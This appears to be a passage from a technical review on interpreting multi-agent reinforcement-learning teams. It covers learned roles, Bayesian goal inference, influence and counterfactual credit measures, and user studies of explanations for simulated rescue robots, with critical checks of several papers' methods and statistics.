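L_TD is the usual error in the team's value estimate, and the λs weight the extra terms. L_I is meant to make roles identifiable from behavior. A separate network predicts an agent's role distribution from its observations and actions so far, and L_I measures how far the prediction is from the real distribution. L_D is meant to make roles specialized. It pushes each pair of agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently, while keeping the number of differences small.

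Calling roles "identifiable" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Wang and colleagues derive L_I from the information that an agent's history gives about its role once its current observation is known. That quantity is always zero, because the role depends only on the current observation. In practice, the guessing network uses a summary of the history, and L_I favors roles that are stable enough to guess from the agent's past.

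ROMA did better than the methods it was compared with on a range of StarCraft maps. On one of the hardest maps, the same agents never won when trained without the two extra terms. L_D accounted for most of the improvement.

To find out what the roles meant, the researchers plotted the agents' role numbers at selected moments and compared the plots with screenshots. In a battle of 10 Marines against 11, at the start, agents in similar positions had similar roles. By step 8, the roles depended on health instead, and the healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire while the others fell back. In another battle, one unit advanced alone toward enemies that explode, and its role was distinct from the others' roles. The researchers described this as a sacrifice to protect the team.

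These readings fit the pictures, but nobody tested whether a person could use the role numbers to predict an agent's next move. Some clusters are clearly not roles, since the dead Marines formed their own cluster. On a map with several unit types, the program's learned measure of how differently two agents behave, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 between types and 0.08 within a type. The researchers suggest using such a measure to decide what counts as a role, but on this map it mostly recovered the unit types, which an observer can already see on the screen.

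*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines roles by the actions agents are allowed to take. The program first learns a numerical description of each action by predicting what the agent will observe next and what reward the team will get. Actions with similar effects get similar descriptions, and a standard clustering method sorts the actions into two to five groups, each of which becomes a role. On most maps, every agent chooses a role every five steps and can take only that role's actions until its next choice.

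On a map where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, the three roles were attacking, moving north or east, and moving south or west. An observer who sees an agent's role therefore knows which actions the agent cannot take for the next few steps. The design guarantees this modest prediction, whereas predictions from ROMA's role numbers have no such guarantee.

RODE performed best on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, including all nine harder ones. Grouping actions at random did no better than QMIX, so grouping them by effect was important. Policies trained with six Zealots also won half their games with three times as many Zealots, without further training.

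The names of the roles are less certain. Wang and colleagues based them on their interpretation of a single game on this map. In one passage, the agents use Role 2 to move to the edges of the map and Role 0 to retreat, but in a later passage the two roles are swapped. This is probably a slip, but an easy one to make, because each of these roles is only a pair of compass directions. Whether moving south counts as retreating or spreading out depends on where the enemies are.

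*R3DM* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for deriving roles only from an agent's past experience. In its example, these methods fail to spread out two firefighting drones effectively. R3DM adds a learned model of what will happen next and rewards agents when different roles lead to different future behavior. This should suit observers better too, since they want to predict what an agent will do from its role.

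### Inferring a goal from actions

Goal inference works from the outside, without access to an agent's network. It asks which goal would make the observed actions sensible. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goal g after t actions is

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g),

where P(g) is the goal's probability before anyone has seen the agent act. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a common rule for the other terms:

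P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q_g(s, a)).

Here Q_g is minus the cost of reaching goal g if the agent starts with action a, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses efficient actions.

Suppose a ground robot stands midway between the victim, four squares to the east, and the obstacle, four squares to the west. It can move only east or west, and both goals are equally likely at first. If its goal is the victim, starting east takes 4 steps in total and starting west takes 6. With β at 0.5, it would start east with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.73. If its goal is the obstacle, it would start east with probability 0.27. After one step east, the probability that it is going to the victim is therefore 0.73. After two steps it is 0.88, and after three it is 0.95.

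The result depends on β. If β were 2, a single step east would already give 0.98. An observer who assumes that a clumsy robot is efficient will become too certain too quickly.

The program also divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If the robot is heading for a charger beyond the victim, and nobody has listed the charger, the program will still end up assigning a 95 percent probability to the victim. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues avoid this by testing each suggested goal separately. In their cooking game, "wants to serve soup" means that an agent holding soup at the serving counter is likely to hand it over. Some agents never took the action associated with at least one suggested goal when they had the chance, which showed that they did not have that goal.

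For two agents with a shared goal, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of both agents' actions. If both ground robots start midway between the two goals and take one step east, the probability that their goal is the victim rises to 0.88. If one goes east and the other west, the evidence cancels out and both goals stay at 0.5. The robots may have split up on purpose, but the program can't infer this unless its list includes plans in which they have different goals.

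Agents also make mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models an agent that plans only a little way ahead and then replans. The paper's program can infer the agent's goal even when the agent backtracks or fails, and it was more accurate than earlier methods that assume less realistic planning.

### Observers that learn

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to act as the observer. One part summarizes an agent's past runs, a second summarizes the current run, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will collect and the places it will visit. Unlike the decoders that forecast OpenAI Five's targets, the observer has no access to the agent's internal memory.

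The agents moved around small grid worlds with walls and four objects. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The observer learned from 120 trained agents and was tested on 120 others of the same kinds. It inferred each agent's kind from past runs and adjusted its predictions.

It also revealed that the sighted agents without memory fell into two groups, which the researchers hadn't known. By comparing the predictions for each group, they saw that one followed walls on the left and the other followed walls on the right. They could see no structure in the observer's summaries until they limited how much information a summary could hold.

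In another experiment, the objects sometimes changed places while an agent was busy elsewhere. If the agent couldn't see the change, it went back to where its favorite object had been. The observer, which could see the whole grid, correctly predicted this mistake, although it was less clear about exactly how far each agent could see.

This work covered only single agents, and in a simpler experiment the observer's predictions were worse for kinds of agent it hadn't trained on. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a successor, ToMnet+, that infers social relationships from agents' past movements and predicts an agent's intended destination with over 80 percent accuracy. Even an accurate observer of this type gives people only predictions, and they still have to put what it has learned into words themselves.

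### What people say when they explain a car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) collected explanations from 54 people. Each watched seven of 14 short traffic animations and learned where a blue car was going. Half read that the car was self-driving. For each scene, they described what the car did, then explained why it chose these actions to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the 986 usable explanations, but not the descriptions.

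Explanations of what would have made the car act differently got slightly lower ratings than the other two kinds, which scored about the same. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation, whatever its kind, seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. In earlier studies of simple algorithms, such as one that checks whether a driver has drunk too much, people instead preferred explanations of what would have changed the result.

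People also mentioned purpose without being asked. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38 percent) contained a phrase that the researchers counted as purposeful. But the most common such phrase was "wait to," and someone who writes that the car waited for pedestrians to cross may only be describing what happened.

Calling the car self-driving made no difference to how much purpose people's explanations contained or how highly others rated them. The rating questions always referred to a self-driving car, so this result is about how people write explanations of humans and machines, not whether they judge those explanations by the same standard.

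Gyevnar and colleagues caution that driving is familiar to most people and that other explanations might work better in domains such as warehouse management. They also leave open whether explanations that mention purpose help people predict what a car will do.

### Whose story is it?

There is a good argument that explanations based on roles and intentions should help observers. If a robot's usual route is blocked, someone who knows its goal can still predict where it will try to go. A goal is also short enough to remember. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that people understand each other this way, using models that help them predict and plan but leave out how the brain works.

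Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which behavior is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the agent pursues that goal. In their view, this definition only measures how well a model fits the behavior, and someone has to choose the model. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese, for example, might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

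A second mouse makes the choice of model more important. If mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B can't tell whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Bluffing makes sense only if the mice are competing, so an observer has to decide whether to model them as rivals or partners before inferring what either one wants.

Animators can also use goal inference in reverse to make characters appear to have particular intentions. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) chooses animated characters' movements so that viewers will infer a given goal, such as helping. This method relies on people inferring goals in a roughly Bayesian way, and *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) cites several experiments, some with more than one agent, that support this assumption.

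Rajcic and Søgaard are right that past behavior is usually compatible with several goals, but some goal labels predict behavior better than others. "This piece of cheese" and "any cheese" lead to different predictions once someone replaces the cheese, and the mouse's response can rule one of them out. The observer's interests determine which differences are worth testing. A supervisor who will never move a gate does not need to know whether a robot is guarding the gate or its location.

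### Testing a label

Suppose that in a team of three robots, robot 1 stays near a gate in almost every game while the other two go out, and observers call it the defender. Three changes to the game would test this label:

| Change | Prediction if robot 1 defends the gate | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the starting places of robots 1 and 2 | Robot 1 returns to the gate | Robot 2 stays at the gate, so the job goes with the starting place |
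| Remove robot 2 | Robot 1 stays at the gate | Robot 1 leaves, so it was only filling a gap |
| Move the gate | Robot 1 follows it | Robot 1 waits at the old spot |

Removing robot 1 itself would also help. If another robot takes over at the gate, defending is a role that the team fills with whichever robot is available. If none does, a supervisor should know this before sending robot 1 for repairs.

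If two identical robots run copies of the same network and receive no identification number, swapping their starting places can't change what happens, because each robot will do what the other would have done there. "Robot 1 is the defender" is then false as a statement about robot 1, however often it has been at the gate.

Methods with built-in roles allow a more direct test, swapping the roles while leaving the robots where they are. With ROMA, one could give robot 2 the role numbers of robot 1 and see whether robot 2 starts to defend, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying this. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) did something similar with language-model agents that search documents to answer questions. They grouped the agents' past turns by behavior and outcome, and turned each group into a role with a written instruction. When they moved roles between agents and turns,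 the tendencies to take certain actions moved too. This is less surprising than it would be with ROMA, because the instruction tells the agent how to behave.

Teams with these learned roles answered 31.5 percent of one set of questions exactly right, compared with at most 20 percent for teams with no roles or with hand-written, random or shuffled roles. The learned roles also had their own training objective, which may explain part of the gain.

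Moving the gate tests robot 1's goal only if the robot can detect the new gate and has the skill to reach it. Rabinowitz and colleagues' agents kept going to an object's old location when they hadn't seen it move, although they still wanted the object. Robot 1 might likewise wait at the old gate only because it hasn't detected the new one. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's abilities first, and then judge its goals by how far it uses those abilities. If robot 1 can find the new gate when that is its only task but ignores it during a game, "defender" is the wrong label. If it can't find the gate at all, the label may still be right for the old layout, but the observer shouldn't rely on it in the new one.

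## Measuring how much one agent influences another

Influence is how much one agent's action changes what another agent does, with everything else held fixed. When two robots arrive at a victim together, one may have followed the other, or each may have come for its own reasons. An observer can't tell which from their roles and goals alone. That requires answering the counterfactual question of whether robot B would have acted differently if robot A had.

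### Copying and shared signals

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this question into a number. They compare B's action probabilities, given what A did, with B's probabilities averaged over everything A might have done:

influence = Σ p(b | a, s) · ln [p(b | a, s) / p(b | s)].

Here a is A's action, s is what B observes and remembers, and the sum is over B's possible actions b. The average p(b | s) is Σ p(b | a′, s) · p(a′ | s), summed over A's possible actions a′. This measure is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if B's probabilities don't depend on A's action.

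Suppose agent A goes left or right with equal probability, and agent B sees A's move and copies it with probability 0.9. If A goes left, B goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Averaged over A's two options, B's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. A's influence on B is therefore 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Perfect copying would give 0.69 nats.

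Now suppose B can't see A, but both can see a light that points left or right. A always follows the light, and B follows it with probability 0.9. Their actions still match 90 percent of the time, so applying the formula to a log of actions that omits the light would give 0.37 again. But A has no influence on B. If someone makes A go right while the light points left, B still goes left 90 percent of the time.

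Jaques and colleagues avoid this mistake by changing only A's action in the input to B's network, keeping B's observations and memory the same. If they can't use B's network, they train a model to predict B's next action and run the same test on that model, so the accuracy of the result depends on the model's accuracy. B must also have time to respond to A's action, so if both robots choose at the same moment, A can influence only what B does next.

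The formula can also understate how much B depends on A, because it weights A's possible actions by how likely A was to choose them. Suppose A goes left 99 percent of the time and right otherwise, and B always copies A. Whenever A goes left, the score is only 0.01, although B depends on A completely. Trained agents are often this predictable, so a low score can mean either that B ignores A or that A rarely does anything unexpected. An observer who wants to know what B would do if A broke down should weight A's possible actions equally, which raises the score to 0.69.

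The researchers designed the measure as an extra reward for agents in two apple-collecting games, and groups trained with it collected more apples in total. One agent moved only when it was going after an apple. When it set off toward an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent's action probabilities changed, because the movement now revealed that an apple was there. This case shows how a high influence score can help an observer find a moment when an ordinary movement works as a message. It doesn't show how often such signals develop, because the researchers found it by looking through the runs of successful agents.

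Moments of high influence are rare. In a second experiment, where agents could send each other symbols, influence was above its average in fewer than 10 percent of steps, so a single average for a whole mission would hide these moments.

### What an action does for the team

A may change B's behavior without changing the team's result, or the reverse. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, measure the effect on the result. The credit for agent i's action is

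Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)),

where a₋ᵢ is what the teammates do at that moment, which stays the same throughout. The part after the minus sign is the counterfactual baseline, the value the team could expect if agent i chose again according to its own policy. If both robots at the heavy object push half the time, robot 1's credit is:

| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
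| **Robot 1 pushes** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | −0.5 | 0 |

These numbers fit the situation better than the per-agent values from value factorization, which gave robot 1 the same 0.375 for pushing whether or not its partner helped. Here, robot 1 gets zero for pushing alone and a penalty for leaving its partner to push alone.

This credit is meant to improve the policy during training, and once training has succeeded it no longer shows how much the team needs a robot. If robot 1 has learned to push every time, its baseline is 1 and its credit is 1 − 1 = 0. An observer who saw that 0 might replace a robot that the team can't do without.

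An older method, difference rewards, compares the action with a fixed default action instead. If the default is to wait, each robot gets a credit of 1 for a joint push, however well trained it is. Foerster and colleagues point out that choosing a default can be difficult. The two robots' credits also add up to 2 for a reward of 1, so they aren't shares of the reward.

### Effects that travel through other agents

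The value estimate Q includes the effects of how teammates later respond to an action, so credit based on Q doesn't show whether the action helped directly or by changing the teammates' behavior.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient died, but a simulation shows that suggesting treatment E would probably have saved the patient. E may be the better treatment, or it may be so obviously wrong that the clinician would have overridden it with one that worked.

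To find out how much of the effect goes through the clinician, the program

1. reruns the case with E in place of C and records what the clinician does,
2. reruns it with everything the AI really did, including suggesting C, but with the clinician's actions from step 1, and
3. compares the outcome with what really happened.

In effect, the clinician reacts to a suggestion that the AI never made. The difference in outcome is the clinician-specific effect.

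The researchers tested this in a simulator, using cases in which treatment had failed and changing one action would very probably have prevented the failure. They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, almost 40 percent of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so it would often have been wrong to assume that these actions were simply better treatments. When the clinician never overrode the AI, the effect was 0, as it should be, whereas an established measure based on causal paths was still positive.

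Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) split the total effect of an action into parts in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82 percent chance of success. If only the later actions of the AI and the clinician had changed, as they would have after the override, the chance would have been about 37 percent. The override's effect on the patient's condition adds the other 45 points. They therefore attribute 45.6 percent of the effect to the agents' responses and 54.4 percent to the patient's state.

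The split depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the patient would have recovered only if both the treatment at step 10 and the later treatments had been different. If the method changed the later treatments first, the patient would still not recover, so it would attribute the whole effect to the patient's state. If it changed step 10 first, the patient would not recover either, but it would attribute the whole effect to the agents.

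The researchers divide the agents' part among them using Shapley values, which average how much each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the group. In the sepsis case, this assigned the clinician 73.5 percent of the blame for not overriding the AI. The reasoning was that a clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient but perhaps not how the AI will respond.

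A score of 0 can be misleading here too. In a delivery game, a language model gave two agents instructions about which objects to fetch and where to take them. When the researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model changed its instructions and sent that agent to a different destination. The language model still scored 0, and the agent that carried the object got all the credit, because instructions don't move objects directly. An observer could wrongly conclude that the language model had played no part in the outcome.

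All these results concern what would have happened in one past run, and records alone can't determine that. Estimating it requires an assumption about how the same luck would have played out after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that outcomes can be ranked so that better luck never leads to a lower-ranked outcome, whatever the situation. In a game where they knew the true answers, using the wrong ranking sometimes caused large errors, but in the sepsis simulator, five other rankings led to similar conclusions.

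### Finding important agents by disrupting them

A cruder approach is to make an agent act at random and see how much the team's reward changes. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a program called EMAI. Trying every combination of agents and moments would take too many simulations, so EMAI gives each agent an extra network that selects, at every step, whether to keep the agent's action or substitute a random one. It trains these networks to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the team's reward close to its usual level. If EMAI seldom replaces an agent's actions, it rates that agent as important.

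To test the ratings, the researchers randomized the top-rated agent's action at every step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomizing the actions of an agent picked by chance. EMAI had the highest ratio in all seven tasks, by 11 to 118 percent. In a StarCraft battle of 27 Marines against 30, the other methods did little better than chance, and some did worse. EMAI picked Marines on the flanks, which were spreading out to surround the enemy.

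This test is close to the definition that EMAI was trained on, so a good result is not surprising. In a more independent test, the researchers added noise to what EMAI's top-rated agent observed. In a battle with eight Marines, this reduced the team's reward by 1.43, compared with at most 0.53 when other methods chose the agent.

Even an accurate EMAI rating measures only how much the team's performance would change if an agent acted at random, which can differ from how much the agent contributes. A robot parked beside a busy aisle may contribute nothing, but EMAI would rate it as important because it could block everyone if it moved at random. EMAI also ignores whether the change is for better or worse, so it would also rate an agent as important if its usual behavior hurt the team more than random actions would.

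Chen and colleagues also showed 36 people replays with the important agents marked. Three quarters thought the agents marked by EMAI matched their intuition better than those marked by other methods, and 58 percent thought EMAI helped identify flaws in the strategy. The survey asked for opinions about the markings and didn't test whether people could predict what the team would do.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) also replaces actions with random ones, but it does so during training and looks for critical moments instead of important agents. The agents tell each other which situations they have already tested so that they don't repeat the work. Each agent learns in its own copy of the environment, so what they share is training experience. The method doesn't measure how one teammate's action affects another's.

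The evidence for MAGIC-MASK is hard to rely on. Randomizing actions at the moments it marked as critical reduced the reward by 15 to 16 percent in four games, compared with 10 to 15 percent for other methods. Maliha and Hougen say a larger drop means the moments mattered more, but then describe their method as having the smallest drop. Some of the comparison figures also look suspicious, because on one measure of how much the policy shifts, each of the four rival methods has exactly the same score in Connect 4, Pong, a card game and a driving simulation. They have planned studies with people but don't report any.

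### Backups and partners

Measures that change one agent at a time underrate agents that can back each other up. If either of two robots at a fire could put it out alone, both get a score of 0, just as IVIPER gave that situation a weight of 0 for both. EMAI can replace several agents' actions at once, so it could learn that the team can spare one robot but not both. It would then probably rate one robot as important and the other as unimportant, and which one it rated as important would depend on chance events in its training.

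Looking at pairs should solve this problem. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, presents a program that scores each agent by how much worse the result would be if that agent followed a simple baseline policy, such as doing nothing. For each pair, it then calculates

(result with everyone) − (result without the pair) − (score of agent 1) − (score of agent 2).

A positive number is supposed to indicate cooperation, and a negative one interference or redundancy. Two small cases show that the formula does the opposite:

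| | Heavy object (both needed) | Fire (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| **Result with both robots** | 1 | 1 |
| **Result with only one** | 0 | 1 |
| **Result with neither** | 0 | 0 |
| **Each robot's score** | 1 | 0 |
| **Pair's score** | 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| **MACIE's description** | Interference | Cooperation |

The formula's sign is reversed. It is the negative of the earlier test for whether two robots' effects add up, which gave 1 for the heavy object.

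MACIE turns its numbers into sentences, so the observer would read the mistake in plain English. For the two robots that can move the object only together, MACIE would report negative synergy but also "positive emergence," because a separate index correctly shows that the robots achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve alone. MACIE's coordination score can also mislead. It correlates the team's joint action at each step with the joint action one step earlier, so robots that repeat themselves could score highly without responding to each other.

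Weinberg tested MACIE on 90 episodes from four scenarios, and it took less than a second per scenario on an ordinary processor. Weinberg cites an average score of 5.07, with a standard deviation below 0.05, as evidence of accuracy. This shows that the scores are stable, but checking whether they are correct would require cases with known answers, like the two in the table.

### Does influence mean coordination?

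Agents can coordinate without influencing each other at the time, although Jaques and colleagues suggest that influence is arguably necessary for coordination and give the example of two agents handling an object together. Suppose two robots have each learned to push a heavy object whenever they see it. They coordinate perfectly, but neither influences the other, because each would push whatever the other did. They did affect each other while learning this convention, but no longer do by the time an observer sees them.

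Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, saw something similar in experiments where two agents could exchange messages before choosing their actions in a simple game. When the rewards were the same in every round, the agents never learned to use the messages. If their interests partly overlapped, each agent settled on one action and kept to it.

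Lowe and colleagues then changed the rewards at random in every round, and now the agents seemed to communicate, because one agent's messages clearly indicated its next action. The researchers call this positive signaling, and distinguish it from positive listening, in which a message changes what the receiver does. To test for listening, they altered the messages and recalculated the receiver's action probabilities. The messages had almost no effect in 89 percent of rounds in the smallest game and 99.9 percent in the largest.

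They also trained agents in a version of the game that replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent. The link between an agent's messages and its own actions was almost as strong as in the normal game (0.198, compared with 0.202). This was because the agent's network used the same internal layers to choose both messages and actions. The link almost disappeared when separate networks chose them.

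These agents accurately announced their actions before taking them, but the messages did not influence the other agents. Only changing the messages revealed this, because an observer reading the message logs would naturally have concluded that the agents coordinated by talking.

On Lowe and colleagues' scale, a message with no effect scores 1.386 in the smallest game and 2.303 in the largest. These minimums are the natural logarithms of 4 and 10, the numbers of messages available in those games. A reader who assumed the scale started at 0 would mistake these scores for signs of strong influence.

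Averaging over situations can hide influence, too. If B copies A in half of all situations and does the opposite in the other half, B always responds to A, but their actions are uncorrelated overall. Researchers therefore have to make the comparison within each situation, as Jaques and colleagues do.

Influence can also be harmful. If robot A stops in a narrow aisle and robot B has to turn back, A has changed B's behavior a great deal and delayed a delivery. The formula does not distinguish this from a helpful signal. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative, but argue that this is less of a concern with messages, since the receiver can ignore any that don't help it. They add that this may not hold in one-off encounters, where the sender has no reputation to lose. Across 100 training runs with various settings, agents that responded more to messages earned higher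 rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. However, runs in which training went well might have produced both agents that responded more to messages and higher rewards.

### Using an influence score

A supervisor needs at least two measurements, because an agent's effect on a teammate and its effect on the result can occur separately:

| Situation | Does B act differently if A does? | Does the result change if only A changes? |
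|---|---|---|
| Both push whenever they see the heavy object | No | Yes |
| Both go to a fire that either could put out | No | No |
| A blocks the aisle and B turns back | Yes | Yes |
| B takes whichever of two equally good routes A leaves free | Yes | No |

Before taking robot A out of service, a warehouse manager could simulate the team with A standing still. Any robot that behaves differently in the simulation needs checking, even if deliveries still arrive on time, because the manager knows that robot from watching it work alongside A. If no robot behaves differently, the manager should also simulate A and each other robot standing still together, one pair at a time, in case one of them is a backup for A that might fail. With ten robots, that takes nine more simulations.

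A score of 0 for two robots that always act alike suggests that they share a cue or a convention. The manager can look for the cue by changing one thing at a time in the simulation. If both robots follow the same light, a broken light will misdirect both, and neither will correct the other.

During a mission, a display could mark the few moments when one robot's action strongly changes another's plans. A mistake by one robot is most likely to spread at those moments, so an observer who can't watch every robot could focus on them.

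The changes in such simulations should be realistic. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail when their input is unlike anything in training, so even blanking out meaningless messages may ruin a team's performance. A robot that spins on the spot might confuse its teammates in the same way, and its high score would be weak evidence of how they respond to its normal behavior. Having the robot stop, take another route or go to a different task would be a fairer test.

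## Do explanations help people predict teams?

Few researchers have tested whether a supervisor who receives a chart of a team's plans can predict the team better than one who receives nothing. Most of the evidence comes from three papers in which Boggess and colleagues gave people charts, plans and answers to questions about simulated rescue robots. People consistently answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with older kinds. But everyone in these experiments received an explanation of some kind, and people could answer many of the questions by applying the text in front of them. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence of understanding than they appear.

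### Five comparisons with rescue robots

| Explanation tested | Compared with | People | Average correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of the most probable plan (2022) | Animation of the same plan | 116 | 1.8 against 0.9, out of 2 |
| Filtered answers to questions (2022) | Unfiltered answers | The same 116 | 5.2 against 2.3, out of 6 |
| Reasons why a requested plan is infeasible (2023) | Reasons from an adapted single-agent method | 88 | 3.1 against 0.6, out of 4 |
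| The three most frequent plans (2026) | A flowchart for each robot | 20 | 4.25 against 3.1, out of 6 |
| Answers with "must" and "may" (2026) | Merged single-agent answers | 21 | Higher for all three types of question |

The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists, paid them bonuses for correct answers, and used attention checks to exclude careless participants. Each person used both kinds of explanation, on different questions, and the researchers varied which came first so that practice wouldn't favor either.

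For the charts, a typical question was which robots are needed to remove an obstacle, and people chose from all seven combinations of three robots. In the 2023 study, people saw a plan that the team could carry out, a second plan that it couldn't, and an explanation of why not. They then judged whether a third plan would work.

The 20 people who compared summaries in 2026 saw tables of who did which task and lists of rules about the order, which Boggess and colleagues had converted from Hasse diagrams. The result supports those tables and rules, but it doesn't show whether people can read the diagrams, which the participants never saw.

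The other 2026 experiment used scenarios with four robots and four tasks. For each type of question ("when," "why not" and "what"), people's average gain was more than twice the standard deviation of their individual gains, a very large effect.

### Questions that people can answer from the text

The sample screens that Boggess and colleagues published show the explanation and the question together. On one from 2022, the explanation is that robot III rescues a victim when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim. The question is whether, "based on the explanation," robot III rescues the victim on the map shown. People have to find the robots on the map, work out which ones are close enough to detect the victim, and apply the "or." This takes some thought, but a person could do it without having seen the robots move, and might forget the condition a minute later.

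Other questions take less thought. One screen from 2026 lists two tasks that will come next and one that may, and people have to select all the tasks that could come next. The correct answer is all three.

None of the three papers describes checking the answers scored as correct against new runs of the team, so a participant who repeated an inaccurate explanation would presumably be marked correct. For example, in the filtered answers from 2022, a rescue can be listed as "most likely" even if the robot usually waits.

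Some questions in 2026 included "maybe" as an answer, which creates a related problem. "Maybe" is correct when the explanation lists a possible requirement, although on a real mission the robot would either succeed or fail. The older explanations never mention possible requirements, so their readers had no basis for choosing "maybe" and would have lost those points however well they understood the explanations.

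### Two scores no better than guessing

In the 2023 study, people given the older kind of explanation got only 0.6 of 4 questions right on average. Guessing yes or no at random would have averaged 2 right answers, and choosing at random among yes, no and "not sure" would have averaged 1.3.

The sample screen from Boggess and colleagues shows how people could do so badly. Participants had to judge a plan in which robots II and III fight the fire, robots I and II remove the obstacle, and robot I rescues the victim alone. According to the new explanation, the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help with the victim. The older explanation gives only the first fact. The plan follows that order, so someone who relied on the older explanation would probably answer "yes" and be wrong. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that participants couldn't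 answer this question correctly without the second fact.

A more cautious reader would have chosen "not sure," which didn't count as correct either. Boggess and colleagues don't report how many people chose each option, so the 0.6 could reflect uncertainty, false confidence or both.

The older method stops at a plan's first failure, but that can't be the only reason for the low score, because two of the four questions involved plans with a single failure. If the older explanations had worked for those, people would have scored about 2. The researchers note that the method could also miss when robots need each other's help.

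Much of the 2.5-point gap may therefore be due to a misleading comparison text. If people with no explanation scored 2 by guessing between yes and no, the new explanations would have improved on that by 1.1 points.

People given the unfiltered answers from 2022 also did no better than guessing. In the sample questions, "when" and "why not" have two possible answers and "what" has five, apart from "I don't know." Someone who guessed on two questions of each type would average 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 correct answers out of 6, and people with the unfiltered answers averaged 2.3. People with the filtered answers averaged 5.2, far better than guessing. But people without an explanation might also have scored above 2.4, because anyone who knew that a rescue takes two robots could have answered some of the questions from the map alone.

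### Knowing the task and knowing the team

Many of the questions are about the task more than the team. For example, the simulation's rules require two ground robots to remove the obstacle, whatever the robots have learned. A person who had read the rules could answer a question about this correctly for any team trained on the task.

A chart of one plan isn't even a reliable source for such rules. It shows which robots did a task, and people have to infer that the task needed those robots. That inference is correct for the obstacle. But any robot can fight the fire, and the inference would lead people to think that only the aerial robot can.

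Part of the gain from the filtered answers also comes from knowledge of the task, because they repeat the user's own rules about cooperation.

The 2026 summary study asked people which robots are most likely to complete a task, which robots can do it, and whether one task must always precede another. The first type of question concerns the team's learned habits. Boggess and colleagues report only the total score for all three types, so we can't tell whether people learned more about this particular team or mainly about what the task allows.

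### The case for these designs

Boggess and colleagues wanted to find out whether their methods improve on existing ones, so an existing method is the right comparison. Because no earlier method existed for decentralized teams, they adapted methods for single agents. If those methods leave out cooperation, that is a fault, and anyone choosing between methods should know how much worse it makes the explanations.

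To keep the comparison fair, both kinds of explanation in 2023 used the same screen layout, so that only the content differed. Participants saw explanations prepared in advance instead of asking their own questions, so everyone judged the same material.

Leaving the explanation on the screen is also realistic. In the described use, an operator in the field consults a program about the robots during a mission and would have no reason to memorize the answers. For the "why not" questions, people see an explanation for one map and then answer a question about another, so they have to apply a reason to a new case.

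These are good arguments. The studies do support the useful conclusion that people can find and apply information about cooperation when an explanation contains it, and that they do badly when it doesn't. Showing that people can predict the robots would also require an answer key based on the robots' behavior and a comparison group that received no explanations.

### What the sample sizes mean

The 2022 results are less precise than they look. Boggess and colleagues say they used paired tests, which compare each person's two scores. Such a test with 116 people has 115 degrees of freedom, but they report 462 for the charts and 1,390 for the answers to questions.

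Those figures are each 2 less than the number of answers, as in an unpaired test that treats every answer as if it came from a different person. Each person answered four questions about charts and animations, for a total of 464 answers, and twelve about the filtered and unfiltered texts, for a total of 1,392.

But one person's answers tend to be correlated, and with charts the correlation seems to have been almost perfect. Scores averaged 1.8 out of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is possible only if nearly everyone got both questions right or both wrong.

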